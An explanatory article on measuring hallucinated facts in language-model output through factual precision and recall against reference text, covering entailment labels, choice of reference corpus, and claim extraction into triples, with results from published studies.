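# Measuring hallucinated facts in language-model output by precision and recall against reference text

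## What is measured and how the method works in outline

A hallucinated fact is a statement that a language model presents as true although the source it should rest on does not support it, such as a wrong date in a biography or a film in which the actor never appeared. Researchers disagree about which source counts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older definition, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and extends it to the model's training data. Under this definition, an answer that repeats a mistake from the training data is false but not hallucinated. Other researchers count false statements about the world as hallucinations too. In reference-based measurement, the evaluator settles the question by choosing a body of text in advance, and a statement counts as hallucinated if that text does not support it.

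A single true-or-false judgment works for a one-word answer but badly for a page of biography, because a long answer makes many statements and some of them are usually wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked ChatGPT for short biographies and found about 35 separate pieces of information in each. They found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They also compared two biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan, one with 66.7% of its pieces of information supported by Wikipedia and the other with 10.0%. A score that requires every piece to be supported gives both biographies a zero.

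A verdict on a whole answer depends on both how often the model errs and how much it writes. If 98% of a model's statements are correct and its errors are independent, about half of its 35-statement answers will contain at least one error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for an August update of ChatGPT, reports both the share of statements with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. A chart for the earlier GPT-5 models, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, adds the number of correct statements per response. In that chart, 9.6% of gpt-5-main's statements were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3, but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct statements per response (5.9, compared with 7.7). An error rate alone doesn't show whether an answer is careful or just says little, so the method also needs to measure what the answer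 leaves out.

### Entailment and its three labels

Researchers use textual entailment to decide whether a text supports a statement. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats this standard wording, which does not require logical proof. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. Strictly speaking, the factory might never have reopened, but no ordinary reader would conclude that.

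Entailment also has a direction. In *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) pairs "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" with "An Irishman won a Nobel prize". The first sentence entails the second, but not the reverse, since the prize might have been for physics.

Where entailment fails, the text may conflict with the statement or may simply leave it open, so most current work uses three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to their annotators with a single premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three hypotheses:

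- "There are animals outdoors" is **entailed**. Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is **contradicted**, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is **neutral**. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise does not settle either point.

A neutral statement is not a half-false one. It may be perfectly true.

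The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues give a harder case, pairing a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These conflict only if they describe the same boat. Splitting a long answer into small statements raises the same problem, since a fragment such as "he moved there in 1990" has no definite meaning until someone fills in the person and the place.

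### From an answer to two numbers

A *claim* is the smallest piece of the output that the evaluator checks on its own. In some methods, such as *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of Min and colleagues' measure, each claim is a short sentence with one piece of information. In others, each claim is a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (France, located in, Europe). A triple may need a *qualifier*, such as a date or a place. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

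The *reference corpus* is the text against which the output is checked. It can be as large as Wikipedia or as small as the one article that the model had to summarise. *Factual precision* is the share of the output's claims that the reference corpus entails. The *reference fact set* is a list of the facts that a good answer should contain, and *factual recall* is the share of those facts that the output states.

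A model called the *extractor* splits the output into claims. A search of the reference corpus then finds the passages relevant to each claim, called its *evidence*. A second model, the *checker*, compares each claim with its evidence and labels it entailed, contradicted or neutral. Factual precision is the number of entailed claims divided by the total number of claims. To measure recall, the evaluator takes each fact in the reference fact set and looks for it in the output. Factual recall is the number of facts found divided by the number of facts in the set.

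To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model writes that Kilimanjaro stands in Kenya, rises to 5,895 metres, has three volcanic cones and takes most climbers six days. The reference corpus is a single encyclopedia article.

| Claim | What the article has on it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Kilimanjaro, located in, Kenya) | The mountain stands wholly in Tanzania | contradicted |
| (Kilimanjaro, height, 5,895 m) | The same height | entailed |
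| (Kilimanjaro, number of volcanic cones, three) | The names of three cones | entailed |
| (Kilimanjaro, usual climbing time, six days) | Nothing | neutral |

Two of the four claims have support, so factual precision is 50%. The climbing time may well be right, but it lowers the score because the article does not mention it. Whether that is fair depends on how the evaluator wants to treat claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts.

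Suppose the reference fact set has five entries: the country, the height, the three cones, the mountain's rank as the highest in Africa, and the first ascent in 1889. The answer states two of them correctly, for a factual recall of 40%. A model that wrote only "Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high" would score 100% on precision and 20% on recall.

Errors in the method itself also affect the score. If the search misses the passage about the cones, the checker will probably label a true claim neutral, which lowers precision from 50% to 25% even though the answer hasn't changed.

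### Two uses of "precision and recall"

Papers on hallucination use precision and recall to score two different things, sometimes within the same paper. One is the content of an output, as in the Kilimanjaro example. The other is a detector, meaning any system that flags hallucinations. A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of actual hallucinations that it flags.

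A detector's precision and recall are separate from the factual precision of the output it checks. If an output contains 100 claims and the reference corpus supports 90 of them, its factual precision is 90%. If a detector flags eight claims and six of those lack support, the detector's precision is 75% (six of eight flagged claims) and its recall is 60% (six of ten hallucinations). A better detector would score higher on both, but the factual precision of the same output would still be 90%. However, if the evaluator uses the detector's flags to compute factual precision, the result is 92%, because 92 claims were not flagged. The detector's errors then affect a score that is meant to describe the output.

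Each part of the pipeline also has its own precision and recall. Hu and colleagues report 92.4% precision and 88.6% recall for an extractor built on GPT-4. These figures measure how faithfully and fully the extractor turned responses into triples, so it could score perfectly on a response full of falsehoods.

Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on long answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia, and measured recall against a target of 32 facts per answer. Claude 3 Haiku reached 65.24% precision and 58.95% recall, while Qwen2.5-14B reached 52.84% precision and 74.05% recall. Haiku's claims were more often right, but Qwen's answers came closer to the target number of supported facts. Neither model is simply the more factual one, because precision and recall rank them in opposite orders.

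### Where the method comes from

The oldest part of the method is the entailment task. In a 2005 contest run by PASCAL, a European research network, participants had to decide whether the first of two short texts entailed the second. The only labels were true and false, so a hypothesis was labelled false whether the text contradicted it or never mentioned it. Later collections separated these two cases, giving three labels. Bowman and colleagues used this existing three-way scheme in a collection of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs, which made it practical to train neural networks on the task.

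In all of these tasks, the system receives the passage to judge against. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) instead presents 185,445 claims that a system must check against Wikipedia, finding the evidence itself. Its labels, Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo, correspond to entailed, contradicted and neutral. Refuted is defined strictly. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The paper's baseline system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but it both chose the right label and produced the correct evidence for only 31.87%.

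FEVER tested systems on claims that people had written one at a time, not on the output of a text generator. *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (Goodrich, Rao and colleagues, 2019) scored generated summaries by extracting triples from each one and from a trusted summary, then computing the share of generated triples that matched. If the generated summary gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1961 and the trusted one gives 1963, the score is 0, whereas a count of shared words gives 0.83 because five of the six words agree. Goodrich and colleagues also tried the idea on Wikipedia introductions in which they had swapped dates, places and people. The word-overlap score ROUGE-1 stayed at 97.08, while their best-known variant, a single model that takes in the text and outputs triples, gave 65.44. Unlike factual precision as defined above, their score leaves out every triple that the trusted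 summary does not address, so neutral claims do not lower it.

In the same year, *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) combined recall with precision to evaluate text generated from tables. The human-written reference texts for this task often include information that is not in the tables, as 62% did in one collection of biographies. The paper's measure, PARENT, uses entailment to correct for this. Its precision gives credit for correct material from the table even if the reference text lacks it, and its recall discounts material in the reference text that the table does not support. In the paper's example, one of three candidate descriptions of the drummer Michael Dahlquist falsely puts him in the Grateful Dead. BLEU, a standard word-overlap score, ranks that description highest, while PARENT ranks it lowest.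 However, PARENT still counts short sequences of words rather than claims.

In 2023, Min and colleagues made the individual claim the focus of evaluation. They split whole biographies into short factual sentences and checked each against Wikipedia, labelling it mainly as supported or not supported. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, though O'Connor notes that scores are much higher now. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score leaves out recall, so a model can raise it by declining to answer or by stating fewer facts.

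RefChecker (2024) combined triples and the three labels in one automatic pipeline, made up of an extractor and a checker, and applied it to question answering, summarisation and other tasks. Hu and colleagues likewise set aside facts that a response omits. *TriQua* (2026) revisits the form of the claim by attaching qualifiers to triples, and compares the resulting claims with those of earlier methods. In that comparison, RefChecker's plain triples did well on simple biographies and much worse on LongFact, a collection whose claims are more complex and abstract.

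## Choosing the reference text and deciding what its silence means

In the Kilimanjaro example, the claim about the climbing time lowered the score only because one encyclopedia article did not mention it. A travel guide might have supported the claim, which would have raised factual precision from 50% to 75% without any change to the output. So before checking any claims, an evaluator has to decide which text to use as the reference corpus and what to conclude when that text neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

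### Possible references

References range from a single name to the whole web, and an unsupported claim means something different against each.

| Reference | Typical use | What an unsupported claim shows |
|---|---|---|
| The text in the prompt | Summaries, questions about a document | The model went beyond the text or against it |
| One gold answer | Short factual questions | The output differs from a few words or adds to them |
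| One encyclopedia article | Biographies and descriptions | The article on the subject conflicts with the claim or omits it |
| All of Wikipedia | Claims on any subject | No Wikipedia passage that the search found supports the claim |
| Curated sites | Subjects that Wikipedia lacks | No page from an approved list supports the claim |
| The open web | Niche or recent subjects | No page that the search returned supports the claim |
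| The training data | Deciding whether the model made something up | The model did not learn the claim from its training text |

A text in the prompt is the easiest reference to defend, because the model had it available and the evaluator knows what it contains. A gold answer is the answer stored with a test question, often just a name. Its author only needed to answer the question, not to list everything else that is true of the subject. With a larger corpus, the evaluator can usually confirm or refute more claims but has less control over the quality of the text, and an inaccurate web page can support a false claim.

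Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference text. They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the claims against the Wikipedia article on each subject and, separately, against 133 approved sites, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They excluded Wikipedia and its copies from the second search. For the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims and the approved sites supported 76.3%. The contradicted share hardly differed (0.8% and 0.7%), so nearly all of the gap came from claims that the approved sites neither supported nor contradicted. One likely reason is that the search kept at most three pages per subject.

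The training data is the hardest reference to use because evaluators can rarely search it. Bang and colleagues argue that it is the right reference for hallucination, but they use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A claim missing from Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere in the training data, so a neutral label against Wikipedia does not show that the model invented the claim.

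Bang and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". No corpus could support a description of it, so the absence of evidence shows that the description is made up. Llama-3.1-405B failed to abstain on 6.88% of such prompts, and Mistral-7B on 86.36%.

### Three settings and their neutral claims

Hu and colleagues built RefChecker's test data around three settings, which differ in the text the model receives. In *zero context*, it receives only a question, and the reference is a Wikipedia paragraph that is not in the prompt. In *noisy context*, it also receives documents from the internet, some of them irrelevant. In *accurate context*, it receives a clean text to summarise, answer questions about or extract information from. In the last two settings, the text in the prompt is also the reference.

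The dataset contains responses to 100 prompts for each setting from seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and the much smaller Alpaca 7B. Claude 2 split the 2,100 responses into about 11,000 triples. Six language-processing specialists then labelled the triples and discarded any that misrepresented the response. Two people independently labelled 23% of the triples and agreed on 95.0% of them. In the noisy-context setting, a triple was labelled "entailed" if at least one passage supported it.

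| Setting | Reference | Triples | Neutral | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero context | One Wikipedia paragraph | 3,319 | 1,818 | 54.8% |
| Noisy context | Retrieved documents in the prompt | 3,420 | 436 | 12.7% |
| Accurate context | Clean text in the prompt | 3,994 | 368 | 9.2% |

The share of neutral triples is about six times as high in zero context as in accurate context. At least some of this gap comes from the reference, so the zero-context share should not be read as the rate at which models make things up when they have no text to work from. With a text in the prompt, a model can stay close to its wording, and Hu and colleagues found that triples which copied more of the text were more likely to be entailed. In zero context, the model has no paragraph to copy. Hu and colleagues checked that each paragraph answered the question but did not require it to cover anything else.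 A response that answers correctly and adds three true details can therefore easily produce three neutral triples.

The short reference is probably only part of the explanation. The average contradiction rate also fell, from 25% in zero context to 13% in noisy context and 6% in accurate context. Models given no text made more outright errors, so some of their neutral claims were presumably also false. The study does not separate the two causes. Doing so would require rechecking the 1,818 neutral triples against a much larger corpus.

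These percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues started from 1,000 examples for each setting and kept the 100 that looked most prone to hallucination. They chose these by asking Falcon-40B, an open model, whether four models' responses were fair according to the reference. In the zero-context setting, that procedure may have favoured questions on which models tend to say more than the reference paragraph does.

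### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

An evaluator might apply either of two standards to a claim that the reference does not mention. *Reference faithfulness* requires the reference to support every claim, while *factual correctness* requires only that no claim is false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the reference and *c* any claim in the answer. Then *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, *R* ⊭ *c* that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts the claim.

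- Under reference faithfulness, *a* contains a hallucination if, for at least one claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c*.
- Under factual correctness, *a* contains a hallucination if, for at least one claim *c*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific, checkable claim and is false.

A contradicted claim fails both tests. The criteria differ only on neutral claims, which always fail reference faithfulness but fail factual correctness only if they are specific and false. One question in the study's data is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the gold answer is "Melbourne". The made-up answers below show the four main cases.

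| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | accepted | accepted |
| Sydney | hallucination | hallucination |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | hallucination | hallucination |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | hallucination | accepted |

The criteria part only in the last case, where the answer adds something true that the reference omits. (The definitions also separate them on remarks too vague to check, such as "Melbourne is a lively city", which only faithfulness rejects.)

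Judging factual correctness takes more work than judging support. An evaluator can tell from the word "Melbourne" alone that neither state's name is supported, but needs another source to find out which is right. Splitting the answer into claims shows which part lacks support, but the evaluator still needs another source to check that part and still has to decide whether lack of support counts as an error.

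### How far the criterion changes the labels

Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of the choice on 900 answers. They took 300 questions from three public test sets and had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer each one. One person checked every answer for factual correctness against the gold answer, using Wikipedia or a web search when that was not enough, and found hallucinations in 401 answers. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. This is a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

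The study then compared automatic labels with the human ones. The strictest method used an entailment model with the gold answer as the premise, and flagged any answer whose probability of being entailed was below 50%. Several language models also judged the answers, once with instructions based on faithfulness and once with instructions based on correctness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the strongest of these judges. The table gives the total errors over all 900 answers and the range of kappa across the three answering models.

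| Method | Criterion | False alarms | Missed hallucinations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | faithfulness | 468 | 6 | 0.03–0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | correctness | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | correctness | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |

Strict entailment flagged 863 of the 900 answers, including 468 of the 499 that the human annotator had accepted. Over 98% of its errors were false alarms, and its agreement with the human labels was barely above chance. The format may be part of the reason, because the single word "Melbourne", without the question, does not entail even a plain sentence about where the Yarra flows. Using the best cut-off for each answering model raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

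GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from 381 to 76 when the instructions changed. It missed more hallucinations (47, up from 4), but its agreement with the human labels rose sharply for all three answering models. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, because it already accepted most of the true additions under the faithfulness instructions. Those instructions told both models to flag anything the gold answer did not support and to use no outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 may have followed them more literally. The study cannot show which model judges faithfulness better, because nobody labelled the answers by hand for faithfulness.

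The correctness instructions were also longer and included a step-by-step decision procedure, which might have helped by itself. To check, the authors gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. The criterion affected kappa far more than the format did. Kappa was 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness versions, and 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness versions.

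A further experiment tested whether additions to the answer caused the false alarms. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to their core, using only deletions. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs of full and short answers. The cuts reduced the average length from 48.4 words to 15.6. Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the short ones (23.2%). Removing the additions eliminated 45 false alarms and caused four new ones. Additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in this sample, but the experiment does not show what caused the rest.

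All of this concerns English questions with very short gold answers. A fuller reference would support more of the additions. Longer outputs may be harder to label under either criterion. With the correctness instructions, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

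### Whether a neutral claim should count as a hallucination

The case for counting neutral claims as hallucinations is clearest when the user supplies the text. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract contains. If the summary adds a true statement about contract law, the reader may take it for one of the terms. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents, and criticize it only for open questions. Faithfulness is also easier to apply consistently, because the evaluator doesn't have to establish what is true in the world.

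Not penalizing neutral claims also creates a bad incentive, because a model can then fill its answers with obscure details that no reference covers, without lowering its score.

The case against counting unsupported claims as hallucinations is stronger for open questions. A gold answer or a single paragraph doesn't cover its subject completely, so a claim's absence from it tells us little about whether the claim is true. Penalising every such claim also favours models that answer in one word, even when users would prefer an explanation. This objection applies to the hallucination rate that Hu and colleagues use to compare RefChecker with other detectors, which is the share of a response's claims that are neutral or contradicted, even in zero context. When they rank the seven models on the human labels, they count only contradictions.

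Ignoring neutral claims would also be a mistake, since some of them are false. A neutral label can also result from a failed search or a checker's error. For open questions, a sensible approach is to report the neutral share separately and have people check a sample of those claims against wider sources. For a summary, the evaluator can count neutral claims as failures, as long as it reports them as unsupported rather than false.

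### Subjects that the corpus does not cover

Wikipedia is the most common reference for open questions, but it has large gaps. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took its test subjects from one million conversations between users and chatbots. It kept roughly 7,900 people, companies, products and other named things, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. Coverage looked best for science and history and worse for newer or more specialised subjects. The study therefore built a separate reference for each subject from the top ten Google results, which left about six usable pages on average. Across the 15 models tested, answers about subjects without a Wikipedia page contained more unsupported claims.

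Saeed and Razniewski found a similar gap with a different method. They had GPT-5-mini write an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then one for each suitable link, so the model's own output determined the subjects. This produced about a million articles. In a random sample of 1,000, Wikipedia had no page for 43% of the subjects. For the other 567, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. If those labels are right and Wikipedia is accurate, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to almost 99%, depending on how many of the unresolved claims are true.

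The share of neutral claims grew as the model moved away from its starting point, Vannevar Bush, from 14.4% at two links to 43.0% at six. Contradicted claims stayed at around 1%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation could not verify the model's knowledge of them. The figures don't establish this. An invented detail about a little-known person will rarely conflict with a short article, so it will usually be counted as neutral. A low contradiction rate is what we would expect if many of the neutral claims were true, but it is also compatible with many of them being false.

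The 133 approved sites had usable pages for 311 of the 433 subjects that Wikipedia lacked. Those pages supported 57.6% of the claims and left 41.8% undecided. The other 122 subjects had no reference text, so the score excludes them. Zhao and colleagues likewise removed every subject for which they found no usable web page. Both sets of results therefore cover only subjects that someone has already written about. Models may well do worse on the excluded subjects, so an evaluator should report how many there were.

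### Errors and outdated facts in the corpus

A reference can also be wrong. If it contradicts a true claim, the claim counts as a hallucination whether the evaluator is measuring faithfulness or correctness. If it contains the same false claim as the output, the claim passes for faithfulness and fails for correctness only if the evaluator looks beyond the reference and notices the mistake.

In one test by Bang and colleagues, a language model writes short questions and gold answers from Wikipedia pages. They checked a subset and found that 2.8% of the gold answers were incorrect. This figure measures mistakes in writing the answers, not the accuracy of Wikipedia. These mistakes made little difference for the models in that study, since even GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 45% of the questions it attempted. But they could nearly double the measured error rate of a better model that was truly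 wrong on only 3% of questions.

Facts also change after they are written down. A model whose training data ends in 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it is still not a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, a reference from 2023 will appear to contradict a newer model's correct answer, "Paris".

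Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by removing time-sensitive questions from their zero-context data. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results don't show how models handle recent events. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the models without web search had training cutoffs ranging from September 2021 to April 2024, yet the evaluators checked them all against the same web pages. Some of the older models' errors may therefore have been outdated facts. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, because GPT-3.5, which had the oldest data, ranked near the top for its share of answers with no errors.

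The neutral label can go out of date too. Saeed and Razniewski ran their tests between January and March 2026, and they note that later edits to Wikipedia or the web may support or refute claims that were unverifiable at the time. Comparing a new model with an old score requires either using the same saved copy of the corpus or rechecking the old output against the new copy.

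## Splitting the output into triples or other claims

After choosing the reference corpus, the evaluator splits the output into claims. The number of claims is the denominator of factual precision, so how the evaluator splits a text affects the text's score, and most texts can reasonably be split in more than one way. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for fact-checking systems, people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences. They produced different numbers of claims for 66 of the sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims than people did for 48 of those 66.

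### What an extractor does

Most current extractors are language models that follow a written prompt. The RefChecker prompt from Hu and colleagues contains the user's question, the model's answer, and instructions to extract triples, one per line, without judging whether the answer is true. In the first of its two worked examples, two sentences about Tesla's robot Optimus become seven triples, such as (Optimus, also known as, Tesla Bot). In the second, the whole answer is "11 years", so the extractor takes the subject from the question and returns (Andre Weiss at University of Dijon in Paris, duration, 11 years).

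The prompt in *TriQua* is much longer, with ten examples and detailed rules. The extractor must replace pronouns with names, keep words such as "may" and "not" inside the relation, and skip opinions. It adds a qualifier when a detail such as a date, place, cause or condition limits what the triple asserts. An unrelated fact about the subject gets its own triple. For example, in a sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics, the year 1903 qualifies the award, but her birth in Warsaw goes in a separate triple.

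*TriQua* compares three formats on the sentences "France is located in Europe" and "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". RefChecker produces plain triples, VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) produces self-contained sentences, and TriQua produces triples with qualifiers.

| Information | Plain triples | Sentences | Triples with qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
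| Location | (France, located in, Europe) | France is located in Europe. | (France, is located in, Europe) |
| Population | (France, has population of, 64.5 million) | One sentence with the figure, the year and the exclusion | (France, has population of, 64.5 million) |
| Year | (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026) | In the same sentence | Qualifier on the population triple |
| Exclusion | (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments) | In the same sentence | Second qualifier on the population triple |

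If only the year is wrong, precision is 75% over plain triples, because one of the four fails, but 50% over sentences, because one of the two fails. TriQua counts each triple and each qualifier as one unit, which makes four units here, so precision is again 75%.

Suppose instead that the population figure is wrong. Three of the four plain triples contain it, so precision probably falls to 25%. Precision stays at 50% for sentences, and at 75% for triples with qualifiers if the checker marks only the figure as wrong. One mistake in one short text can therefore produce a score of 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the format. Scores from different extractors are not comparable, even when the reference corpus and the checker are the same.

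### The case for triples

The extractor has to fill three slots for each triple, which makes it clearer where a claim begins and ends. A "short sentence with one piece of information" is harder to define, and such sentences often overlap. *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the RefChecker paper, illustrates this with a sentence about the song "I Ran (So Far Away)". The sentence names the original performers, A Flock of Seagulls, describes them as an English new wave band, and gives a wrong year, 1983.

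Splitting the original sentence into short sentences gives five claims. One is only that the song "was originally performed", and another adds the band's name. Splitting it into triples gives three claims, for the performer, the year and the type of band. The wrong year therefore reduces precision to 80% with short sentences and 67% with triples. One of the triples also gives 1983 as the year of the song's release, while the original sentence is about its performance.

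Hu and colleagues tested whether the format also affects how well checkers work. They had seven checkers label the 2,100 responses from their dataset in four ways: as a whole, by sentence, by short sentence (which they call a sub-sentence) and by triple. They then merged the labels for each response into one, which was contradicted if any claim was contradicted, and otherwise neutral if any claim was neutral.

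They scored the merged labels against human labels using macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for a label into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table shows the scores out of 100. AlignScore and RoBERTa-NLI are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another.

| Checker | Whole response | Sentence | Sub-sentence | Triple |
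|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| Three classifiers built on Mistral 7B (average) | 46.1 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |

Six of the seven checkers did best on triples. Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from checking triples instead of whole responses, but that figure matches the results only if Claude 2 is left out. With Claude 2 included, the gain is 7.7 points. The published version of the paper drops Claude 2 from the comparison.

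Claude 2 scored almost six points lower on triples than on sentences. The merging rule may explain part of this. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, it will wrongly reject about 23% of fully supported responses that contain five claims. A checker that makes many such mistakes can do worse when responses are split into more pieces. Claude 2 often labelled neutral triples as contradicted.

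GPT-4 gained only 2.9 points from checking triples instead of whole responses, while AlignScore gained 11.6. Splitting seems to help most when the checker has trouble with a long passage. The comparison may favour triples somewhat, because the human annotators labelled triples too.

An extractor can also misstate or miss claims. Hu and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each triple was faithful to the response and then add any missing claims. People checked 30 samples and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 93.7% of the precision judgments and 91.9% of the recall judgments.

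| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 88.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude 2 | 89.8% | 86.6% | 6.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7% | 80.2% | 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.2% | 68.2% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B after training | 90.5% | 84.8% | 1.7 |

Every extractor had lower recall than precision, so omitting claims was a bigger problem than misstating them. The trained version of Mistral 7B learned from triples that Mixtral had extracted from 10,000 responses, and it scored higher than Mixtral on both measures. These models are older, and newer ones probably do better, at least on simple text.

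### What triples leave out

The main weakness of a plain triple is that it has no place for a date or condition. For example, a checker given only (Trump, president of, US) cannot determine which year the output refers to. In the France example, RefChecker keeps the year, but in a separate triple from the population figure. Evidence from any year might therefore appear to support or contradict that figure.

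*TriQua* tests how much this matters on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues used and on 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions, which cover subjects such as psychology and virology. Qwen3.5-397B split all the texts. Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 then judged whether each claim was faithful to the text and whether it made sense on its own. Ranges in the table show the two judges' results.

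| Measure | Plain triples | Sentences | Triples with qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the biographies | 3,253 | 3,567 | 3,565 |
| Claims from LongFact | 5,198 | 10,686 | 10,032 |
| Faithful, biographies | 99.2–99.5% | 99.1–99.6% | 99.1–99.6% |
| Faithful, LongFact | 90.6–92.9% | 95.7–97.0% | 98.1–98.5% |
| Self-contained, LongFact | 91.3–92.4% | 96.8–98.0% | 94.2–95.4% |

The format made almost no difference to faithfulness on biographies, where most facts, such as a birthplace or an award, fit into a triple. On LongFact, 7–9% of the plain triples misrepresented the text, compared with about 2% of the triples with qualifiers.

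RefChecker's low claim count may be the more serious problem. It extracted about half as many claims from LongFact as the other two methods. Coarser splitting probably does not explain the difference, because RefChecker produced more claims than VeriScore in the France example. It probably omitted much of the content, though *TriQua* does not measure how much of each text the claims cover.

The faithfulness test also misses the fault in the Trump example. Under its instructions, the judge accepts a claim that drops a date or place as long as the core statement stays the same. "Alice played for Team B" therefore passes as a faithful version of "Alice played for Team B in 2008". The judge rejects a claim only for more serious changes, such as dropping an "if" or a "might". Plain triples could therefore be less faithful than these figures suggest.

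Some of TriQua's advantage may come from its prompt. RefChecker's published prompt has two examples and almost no rules, so a longer prompt might improve its triples too. The judges found a misused qualifier in only 1–2% of the claims that had one.

VeriScore's sentences were the most likely to make sense on their own, but *TriQua* reports that this was sometimes because VeriScore added information that was not in the text.

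### When splitting helps

Splitting may not be worthwhile for a single short claim. *TriQua* includes a test on ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims with the evidence supplied. A model either judged each claim whole, or split it and accepted it only if every piece had support. Judging the claim whole gave the best overall F1 with all five models tested. With Qwen3.5-397B, the scores were 86.2 for whole claims, 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With the other four models, TriQua scored two to four points lower than judging the claim whole.

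TriQua did worse mainly because it rejected claims that ClearFacts labels as supported. Its developers examined 50 of these rejections from the model with the largest gap. In 23 of them, the original claim was flawed, for instance by overstating the evidence, so TriQua was arguably right to reject it. In another 20, the checker was too strict about one of the pieces. Bad splitting caused only four of the errors.

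The rule that every piece must have support therefore did more damage than the splitting. The ClearFacts result is a good reason not to split one-sentence answers, but it is a weak argument against splitting a page of biography when measuring factual precision, which doesn't require every piece to have support.

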